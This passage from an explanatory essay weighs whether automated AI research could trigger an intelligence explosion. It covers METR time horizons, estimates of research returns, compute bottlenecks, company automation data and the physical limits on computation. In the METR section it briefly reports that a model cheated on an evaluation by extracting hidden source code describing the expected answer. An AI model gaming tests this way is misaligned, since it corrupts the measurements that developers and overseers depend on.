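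Any loop with a fixed minimum time, however short, is certain to fail the Zeno condition. Ord's claim that fast loops soon run out of improvements is a judgement about engineering, and he offers no measurements to support it. That claim matters more in practice than the Zeno condition, because 32 million useful improvements in a year would transform AI even though their sum would be finite.

### The phases of an explosion

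If there is a floor, and each round raises capability by a constant percentage, Ord expects an explosion to go through these phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential progress at roughly today's pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and each round gets shorter, so the growth rate itself rises. Growth is faster than exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Fully automated research continues at a new, much higher exponential rate.
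4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

The equations with singularities might describe the second phase well but fail when the third begins. If each round in the third phase added a constant amount instead of a constant percentage, growth would be linear.

The plateau depends on a separate ceiling, not on the floor. Physics may set that ceiling, but Ord thinks progress could stop much earlier. Neural networks might be a poor design compared with the best possible use of the same computers, or the available training data might lack the information needed for certain skills. He therefore warns against assuming that an AI at the end of an explosion would be all-knowing or perfectly rational.

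Even the early phases may not happen. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord said recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the word "probably". He also thinks AI research could become dangerously fast without one. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### What would become infinite

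The theorem establishes when a number called A becomes infinite, but it doesn't specify what A measures. Researchers have no agreed scale for intelligence, and the choice of scale can change how progress appears. For example, chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the Elo scale, which ranks players. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, and on that measure they have improved exponentially.

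Other changes of scale can create or remove a singularity, but this one can't, because a quantity and its logarithm go to infinity together. Ord borrows a distinction from physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, in 1916, contained an infinity at the black hole's outer boundary. Physicists later showed that this was a *coordinate singularity*, which results from the choice of coordinates and disappears when better ones are used. The infinity at the centre is an *essential singularity*, which no change of coordinates removes.

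Ord's average time between mistakes has a coordinate singularity, and it can follow the power law exactly. Suppose that an AI system gets 10% of its tasks wrong, and that this error rate falls by one percentage point a month. Let A be the average number of tasks per mistake. It starts at 10, reaches 20 after five months and 100 after nine, and is infinite after ten. In symbols, with *t* in months,

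A = 100/(10 − t), so dA/dt = A²/100

This is the power-law equation with a growth exponent of 2. An analyst who fitted it to the data would find the correct exponent and correctly predict a singularity in month ten. But reliability, measured as a percentage, has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

### METR's time horizon

Ord thinks one of the most widely used measures of AI progress behaves in a similar way. METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. To calculate it, METR times people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, fits a curve that gives each system's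 chance of success at each length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

Suppose that a system's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. It would complete 90% of one-hour tasks with a horizon of 9 hours, 99% with a horizon of 99 hours, and 99.9% with a horizon of 999 hours. With an infinite horizon, it would complete every task of the kinds in the test, whatever its length. But it might still be unable to learn continually from experience or think of an original idea, and a rival system might solve harder problems with much less computing power.

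The horizons so far show no sign of a singularity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, the curve that the power law produces when its exponent is above 1. However, equal proportional increases in the horizon may not be equal gains. In October 2026 the statistician William Fithian, in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

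METR warns that the longest horizons are hard to measure. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite take a person eight hours or more, and in May METR added a notice to its results that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that correcting for this might lower the best systems' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out no change or a reduction as large as 60%. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended heavily on how the evaluators treated cheating, such as when the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer to one task.

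METR's next update, in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. AI systems did worse where the work called for judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A computer can't easily check either kind of work, so an infinite time horizon on checkable tasks would not show that AI had mastered such work.

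Results from one field can also be a poor guide to another. METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares horizons at 80% reliability with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on their own research work. He puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes in OpenAI and 9 in Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's scale. Part of the gap comes from different ways of timing people. METR times skilled outsiders, and Naam notes that a specialist in the work might be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the METR-based estimates would be three or four times too high.

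A measure of this kind could become infinite while the benefit remained small. Suppose an AI system's mistakes cost a company $100,000 a year. Doubling the average time between mistakes halves that cost, saving $50,000 a year. The next doubling saves $25,000, the one after that $12,500, and so on. After infinitely many doublings, the measure is infinite, but the company has saved only $100,000 a year.

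## Diminishing returns and the measured strength of the feedback

Each round of improvement has to produce enough to sustain the next, however short the rounds become. Two things could prevent this. First, ideas get harder to find, so a fixed amount of research brings smaller and smaller percentage gains. Second, research also depends on computing power, experimental results, data and human decisions, and even a huge number of AI researchers will achieve little if they are all waiting for one of these.

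The first effect is well known outside AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed much more research labour to maintain the same rate of progress. The returns ratio, which must be above 1 for the software feedback to sustain itself, accounts for this. But it treats research input as a single quantity, so it can't show what happens when AI labour becomes plentiful while other inputs stay scarce.

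### How a scarce input limits research

Suppose that research output R depends on research labour L and on the computing power available for experiments, E, and that all three are 1 today. Economists often combine two such inputs with this formula:

R = [½L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The number σ, called the *elasticity of substitution*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. As σ approaches 0, R becomes the smaller of L and E, so extra staff without extra computers add nothing. If σ is 1 or more, enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. (At exactly 1, economists use the formula's limit, which is the square root of L × E.)

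When σ = 0.5, labour and computing power are poor substitutes and the formula simplifies to

R = 2LE/(L + E)

If AI multiplies L by 10 while E stays at 1, R rises to 20/11, or about 1.8. With 100 times the labour, R is 1.98, and with a billion times, it is still just below 2. An unlimited supply of AI researchers could therefore at most double research output.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Highest possible output |
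|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | no limit |

The limit weakens the feedback long before output reaches it. With σ = 0.5, a 1% rise in labour raises research output by E/(L + E) per cent, which is half a per cent at the start and an eleventh of a per cent once labour has grown tenfold. The returns ratio must be multiplied by this fraction. A ratio of 1.9, which is at the high end of recent central estimates, would become 0.95 at the start and 0.17 after the tenfold rise. Both are below 1, so the feedback would be too weak to sustain itself even at the start.

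E can also stand for other inputs. In Tadepalli's model, E is the human staff who do the tasks that AI can't. Chan and colleagues add data, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and coding, where a model can learn from whether its own attempts succeed. The same approach suits AI research, but progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments. Training runs, which sometimes take three months or more, also put a practical limit on how short Ord's "generation time" can be.

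### Estimates of the returns ratio

To compare the growth of AI efficiency with the growth of research input, Tadepalli combines four measures of efficiency:

- The computing cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware, improved 3.2-fold a year.
- The computing power needed to train a language model to a fixed level improved 2.7-fold a year between 2012 and 2023.
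- The same measure for image recognition improved 2.5-fold a year.
- Improvements to language models that work equally well at every scale added only about 1.1-fold a year.

Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first measure, because it is the closest to the quantity the model uses, and splits the rest equally. The weighted average is a 2.5-fold improvement each year, or 1.33 doublings. The number of staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing 1.33 by 1.24 gives a returns ratio of 1.07.

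Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho made one from computer chess in 2024. Three more sets of estimates followed in 2025, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and by Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Estimate | Data | Central value | Range | Gain in efficiency when research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8-fold |
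| Eth and Davidson (2025) | several fields | – | 1–4 | 2- to 16-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7-fold |
| Tadepalli (2026) | mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1-fold |

The chess estimate is now mainly of historical interest, since it predates coding agents and concerns programs that play a single game. The later estimates all have central values above 1, but only the language-model estimate has a range entirely above 1. These estimates are less independent than they look, because several rely on the same few studies of algorithmic progress and on headcounts from the same few companies.

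A more serious problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years as staff. If experiments contributed to the progress, dividing by staff growth alone gives the researchers too much credit. Ho and Whitfill also calculated a growth rate for research input that includes computing power for experiments, and this rate is about a third higher than the rate for staff. Dividing by it instead lowers Tadepalli's ratio from 1.07 to 0.8.

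The efficiency figure matters even more. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. Current estimates support the claim that self-sustaining feedback is possible, but they are too imprecise to show whether the ratio is above or below 1.

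### The dispute over computing power

Whether experiments are a bottleneck depends on σ, and the main attempt to measure it produced two opposite results. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to salaries, a company should move much of its spending towards it if the two are good substitutes, but keep using them in much the same proportions if they are poor substitutes.

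Tadepalli reports two regressions by Whitfill and Wu. When they counted all the computing power used for research, they estimated σ at 2.58 (standard error 0.34). This is far above 1, which would let AI labour replace scarce computing power without limit. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest current models, they estimated σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value makes no sense here, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

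The two regressions use different measures of input. If a company's computing power grows tenfold while the largest training runs also become ten times bigger, the computing input rises tenfold in the first regression but doesn't change in the second, because the company can still run only the same number of full-size experiments.

The choice between them depends on how well small experiments predict what will work at full size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs, and that more research might improve these predictions. In that case the first regression is closer to the truth. A 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues is evidence for the second. They retrained older language models with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed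 a factor of 2,700, and only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Small experiments alone would have been a poor guide to the value of most of these improvements.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an extreme formula to show what this could mean for an explosion. Capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving A further does nothing until someone builds more computers.

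But they also offer a reason to doubt that the past is a guide. Companies were rapidly increasing their computing power, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have reason to do what university laboratories already do and look for methods that make better use of small training runs, though nobody knows how much they would find.

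Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's results inconclusive and suggest ways to settle the matter. The best would be for companies to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A much cheaper way is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Until someone does this, the data don't justify confidence that limited computing power will stop an explosion, or that it won't.

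### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this question directly. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which people have used for everything from a technology that contributes a little to its own progress to one that does all of its own research. They separate three claims instead:

- *R&D automatability* means that AI can make technological improvements on its own that are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost.
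- *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI alone is enough to make progress in AI speed up, without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs.
- An *intelligence explosion* means that AI capability becomes infinite in finite time.

Fully automating research does not guarantee that progress accelerates, because automated research can still run into diminishing returns. Even if progress does accelerate, the acceleration may stop, or may continue without reaching infinity by any date. Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" much more loosely, for any AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months. The two papers can therefore seem to disagree about an explosion when they are discussing different events.

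Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the three links in this loop, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. They use the returns ratio for the link from research effort to algorithms, and get a ratio of 1 by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple each year. To estimate the link from algorithms to capability, they compare the ECI scores of past models with the computing power used to train them. Multiplying efficiency by *e* (about 2.7) adds roughly 6.5 ECI points.

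That leaves the link from capability to research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. So they work out how strong it would have to be. If one more ECI point raises research effort by a proportion x, the condition is

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

Each point must therefore add about 15% to research effort. Equivalently, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which must double research effort to produce the next doubling. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

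To estimate the real figure, Cunningham and colleagues look at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period. By 2026, Anthropic staff who answered a survey reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

ln(4)/16 = 0.087

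or about 9% a point, which is well short of 15%. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the gain would have had to be nearly twelvefold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from people judging their own productivity, and labour is only one of the inputs to research. Both problems make the true feedback weaker than 9%. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each extra point has been rising. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would be unlikely to increase that share so much unless it found the models increasingly useful.

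The threshold itself is uncertain too, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates. If research inputs still triple each year, these give very different thresholds:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Returns ratio | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

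With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. By this calculation the loop is most likely too weak, but the calculation is very rough, and a better measurement of one growth rate could reverse the finding. The same rate causes most of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model.

Even if the product exceeds 1, it may later fall back below 1. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power in a training run, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may accelerate for a while, but even if AI eliminates that process's use of computing power, the whole run becomes only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are very likely.

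The acceleration might also be confined to certain kinds of work. AI could become extremely good at tasks with a clear score, such as improving an algorithm, while remaining mediocre at work whose quality is hard to check. Because the feedback loop requires only the skills that help with AI research, it could speed up for some time without a matching rise in economic output. This makes rapid AI progress weaker evidence of rapidly growing benefit.

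### How far the loop is from the threshold

Naam believes the distance is much greater. In a guest post on the blog Noahpinion, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but with diminishing returns, and he doubts that it could run away to superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

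With Cunningham and colleagues' central figures, the product of the three links is 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56, so the loop would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. But this relies on the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Respondents to a wider METR survey of technical workers, published in May 2026, reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold. With those figures in the same formula, the loop would need to be between 3.6 and 7.3 times stronger. Much of the difference between the two estimates could therefore depend on how far one trusts people's reports of their own productivity.

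Chan and colleagues see more urgency in the evidence. They conclude that diminishing returns probably would not prevent an intelligence explosion, in their looser sense of the term. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, published their paper on 28 September 2026. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent researchers in machine learning, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

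Their main evidence is Ho and Whitfill's work, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns ratio in three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster than today within about 18 months if the ratio stayed at those levels after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared. A company that fully automated its AI research could start with the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now.

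Full automation has not happened, and the condition of "no other bottleneck" assumes an answer to the dispute over computing power, on which Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. They also say they lack direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow things down, and that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. Their case for urgent preparation doesn't depend on the explosion being likely, because even a modest chance of an event this large may justify preparing.

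They agree with Cunningham and colleagues, whom they cite, that the productivity gains so far are below the threshold, but they say newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam also accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI. So the disagreement is mostly about how fast the loop will strengthen, which past measurements of its strength can't settle.

Forecasts differ for the same reason. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November forecast from the AI Futures Project,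 the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. According to the forecast's title, the explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 "after all".

### What automated research looks like inside the companies

Company data show more directly how capability affects research effort. The most systematic data come from an index that Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of Anthropic published in September 2026. As Tadepalli describes it, they divided the company's model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

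This is very fast growth, but the share of tasks AI does doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. The true effect could be larger, because AI also helps with much of the remaining work. Naam notes that in Anthropic's data AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of tasks but completes none entirely by itself. Anthropic has released only the totals, not the tasks or their individual ratings, so outsiders can't check whether the remaining work includes the hardest parts.

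Growth in code can also overstate growth in research. At Anthropic, the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and the number of lines each engineer merged per day grew about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. More code can mean more research, but it can also mean longer programs or more attempts at the same problem. The fourfold gain that staff reported is only half as large as the increase in code.

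OpenAI's figures are harder to reconcile. GovAI's summary of the Chan paper cites the company's report that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Naam looks at how often the systems need help: on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86% of the time. The July result was similar to the average for the first seven months of the year.

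Both descriptions can be accurate, because a system may finish many long tasks when a person is there to correct it and still be unreliable alone. The second measure is more relevant for a loop that has to run without people. If a system had an 86% chance of success on each of 20 tasks in a sequence, it would complete all of them only about 5% of the time, assuming that failures were independent and it could not recover from them. This calculation is pessimistic because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but it shows why success on short tasks doesn't quickly lead to independent research.

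In tests, recent models generally beat people on optimisation problems, even when the people have between 8 and 40 hours, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced staff can complete in hours or days. Models' judgement about research may also be improving. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions that come up in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

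In July 2026, METR published a test that measures diminishing returns more directly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. METR counted the cost of running the agents and their experiments, and the competition's maintainer judged whether the agents' changes were good enough to accept. METR estimated from interviews with human contributors that their labour cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

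The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars a run. Returns to human labour fell much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the low branches and can't reach any higher. Buying more AI labour of a fixed quality can therefore be a poor substitute for better AI, but the agents' curve comes from a single run on one small problem, so it can't show how an entire company's research would go.

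### What measurements over a finite range can show

All this evidence covers a limited range of progress. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, algorithms for training language models became 700 times more efficient between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings. An estimate of the returns ratio from that period can be a reasonable guide to the next few doublings, but not to all the later ones.

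Suppose the returns ratio has been exactly 1.5 so far. It might stay at 1.5 forever, or it might stay there for ten more doublings, a further thousandfold gain, until researchers have found the best algorithms that exist and progress stops. The data so far would look the same in both cases, as in the earlier equation with a ceiling at K. The second case would still include an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense, with years of progress in months, but it would end at a finite level.

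In Chan and colleagues' calculation, which uses a power-law equation with a constant returns ratio above 1, progress is ten times faster once nine-tenths of the time to the singularity has passed. If that takes 18 months, the equation reaches infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues do not predict this, and say that progress accelerates only while the ratio stays above 1. The equation may be useful for the first 18 months but not for the last two.

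A low estimate is not conclusive either, because a loop that is too weak today may become strong enough as AI takes over more of the research, as Cunningham and colleagues think could happen. New data could make a fast rise in the next few years look much more or less likely. They could not establish an endless rise, because any record will contain only finitely many doublings. Claims about growth beyond the record need a different kind of argument, such as one from the physical limits on computation.

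## Physical limits on computation, resources and time

The laws of physics may set a ceiling on how far AI can improve. Every computer is a physical object, and physicists have derived limits on what any such object can do. These limits apply to machines that an AI might invent as well as to today's chips. If they are correct, a finite amount of matter and energy can carry out only a finite amount of computation in a finite time. Step 2 of the argument, read literally, would then require an unlimited supply of matter, energy or time.

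### Heat, speed and memory

The limit closest to affecting real computers concerns heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much energy as heat:

k_B T ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, erasing a bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd (2000) explains why this minimum exists. The basic laws of motion are reversible, so the information in an erased bit can't vanish and instead passes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat.

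Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer could carry out any computation in reversible steps, which in principle need not release any heat. But real computers make mistakes, and correcting them means erasing the incorrect bits, which does release heat.

Speed has a limit of its own. Margolus and Levitin (1998), in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a physical system needs a minimum time to change into a fully distinguishable state:

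t ≥ h/4E

In this formula, h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. A system can flip between two states at this rate, but it can pass through a long sequence of different states only half as fast. Each joule therefore allows at most about 3 × 10³³ steps a second in such a sequence. The computer has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies the systems that run at the maximum speed.

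Lloyd applied the limit to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, E would be mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. Using the faster two-state rate, he got

4E/h = 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't help, because each one then runs more slowly and the total stays the same.

Nobody knows how to build such a computer. To use its full memory, it would have to turn all its matter into radiation at more than half a billion degrees. Even with one error in ten billion operations, clearing the errors would take an energy flow of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, with each atomic nucleus storing a bit, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues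 that because real clocks are imperfect, the limits are tighter than Lloyd's by a factor of a thousand for parallel computation and a billion for serial computation.

For memory, physicists use two related formulas. The Bekenstein bound limits the information inside a sphere of radius R that contains energy E:

I ≤ 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate of what his computer could actually store is much lower, about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

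The other formula depends only on the sphere's surface area A:

I ≤ c³A/(4Għ ln 2) bits

where G is the gravitational constant. For the same sphere, this gives about 7 × 10⁶⁷ bits. The figure is so much higher because it allows for as much mass as the sphere can hold before it becomes a black hole, which is about seven times the mass of the Earth. With exactly that much mass inside, the two formulas give the same answer.

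### The distance from present AI

A current AI chip uses about a kilowatt and performs roughly 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second. Each operation consists of many simpler logical steps, perhaps thousands, so the chip performs very roughly 10²⁰ steps a second. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would be about 5 × 10³⁰ times faster, or 102 doublings.

That gap leaves enough room for almost any explosion in the models discussed earlier. But exponential growth soon reaches even a very distant limit. A process that doubled its computing speed every month would cross the gap in eight and a half years.

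Heat would become a problem much sooner. By the same rough figures, the chip uses about 10⁻¹⁷ joules for each logical step, only a few thousand times Landauer's minimum. Chips that erase information at every step could therefore become at most a few thousand times more efficient at room temperature. To go further, engineers would need reversible designs, colder machines or more power. More power is available in principle, since the Sun gives off about 10¹⁴ times as much as all the electricity people use.

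Ord points out that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of the physical limits. He also notes that the solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and that growth beyond it would be "slow and cubic". An AI might therefore spend a very long time at a limit set by the Sun, well below the physical limit for the whole galaxy.

### Growth at the speed of light

The fullest attempt to turn such limits into a limit on benefit is by Anders Sandberg and David Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* They start with the economy. If output grows by 2% a year for 100,000 years, it is multiplied by

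1.02¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁸⁶⁰.

If world output grew by 2% a year from about $100 trillion, it would reach about $10⁸⁷⁴ a year after 100,000 years. In that time, people or machines travelling at nearly the speed of light could at best settle the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years across.

The resources within reach grow much more slowly than the economy in this example. After *t* years, an expansion at light speed has filled a sphere with a radius of *t* light years. If matter is spread evenly, the amount inside is proportional to *t*³, and its yearly growth rate is 3/*t*. That rate is 2% after 150 years and 0.003% after 100,000. Exponential growth at any constant rate eventually overtakes *t*³.

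Sandberg and Manheim then ask what return humanity could earn by investing everything it has now. They put the present value of all human production at $50 quadrillion. Their own inputs, $100 trillion a year discounted at 2%, give $5 quadrillion, but the difference hardly affects the results. They imagine that people settle the whole galaxy at once and turn its 3 × 10⁴² kilograms into something valuable, which is generous because only about 6.5% of that mass is ordinary matter.

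| Use of the galaxy for 100,000 years | Total value | Average yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| Its entire mass becomes plutonium, at about $5 a milligram | $1.5 × 10⁴⁹ | 0.075% |
| Its mass becomes 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, who each produce $1 million a year | $4 × 10⁵¹ | 0.08% |
| Each of these people produces as much as the whole world does now | $4 × 10⁵⁹ | 0.1% |
| Each produces $10¹⁰⁰ a year | $4 × 10¹⁴⁵ | 0.3% |

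Even if settlement took only 60,000 years, the shortest time that light speed allows, the last case would return only about 0.5% a year.

These rates are averages over a very long period, so they don't rule out rapid growth at the start. In the third case, the galaxy's yearly output is 4 × 10⁴⁰ times the world's today. An economy growing at 2% a year would reach that level in about 4,700 years, and light would cross less than 5% of the galaxy in that time. At 30% a year, the rate Erdil and Besiroglu call explosive, it would take about 360 years.

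The low returns also depend on an economic assumption, which physics alone doesn't settle, about how much value each person or kilogram can provide. A number as large as 10⁸⁶⁰ takes fewer than 3,000 bits to write down, and Sandberg and Manheim accept in their appendix that the value a physical system can represent might grow exponentially with its memory. Their claim that long-run growth can be no faster than *t*³ is therefore less well supported than their claim that value is finite. The second claim requires only a finite number of possible arrangements of matter and their further argument that preferences over finitely many arrangements can always be expressed in finite numbers.

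### How much information a galaxy could hold

Sandberg and Manheim give two very different limits on how much information the Milky Way could store. The first starts from the area formula, which allows about 10⁶⁶ bits in a cubic centimetre. They multiply this by the 10⁶⁸ cubic centimetres in a sphere as wide as the galaxy and get 10¹³⁴ bits. The second, the Bekenstein bound for the same sphere containing the galaxy's actual mass, is 2.5 × 10¹⁰⁶ bits.

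The first figure is higher mainly because it ignores how much mass is available. To store 10⁶⁶ bits, a cubic centimetre would have to contain about 70% of the Earth's mass, packed into a black hole, and the galaxy has far too little matter to fill every cubic centimetre this way. The multiplication is also a mistake, because the formula depends on surface area and the areas of many small regions add up to far more than the area of the sphere around them. Applying the formula once to the entire sphere lowers the limit to about 4 × 10¹¹¹ bits. The Bekenstein figure is the better guide, but both figures are finite.

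Sandberg and Manheim calculate a limit of 8.3 × 10¹²¹ bits for the reachable universe, the region that something leaving Earth at light speed could eventually reach. In *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports a similar limit of about 10¹²² bits, which the physicist Raphael Bousso derived from the universe's accelerating expansion. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations on 10⁹⁰ bits since it began.

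### Why most of the universe is out of reach

Space itself may be infinite, but that would not make the reachable part infinite. The universe is expanding, and its expansion is speeding up. Distant galaxies are receding so fast that a spacecraft leaving now could never catch them, even at the speed of light. The boundary of the region it could reach is called the *event horizon*, and its present distance is

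χ = c ∫ dt/a(t), taken from now to infinity

where a(t) is the size of the universe relative to today. Each short stretch of the journey covers a distance of c dt, and dividing by a(t) converts this into distance on today's map. If the integral converges, even an endless journey covers only a finite part of that map.

Sandberg and Manheim put the horizon of the reachable universe at 14.5 billion light years. The observable universe, the region whose light has already reached Earth, has a radius of about 46.5 billion light years, so only about 3% of its volume is still reachable. That fraction is falling as more galaxies pass out of reach.

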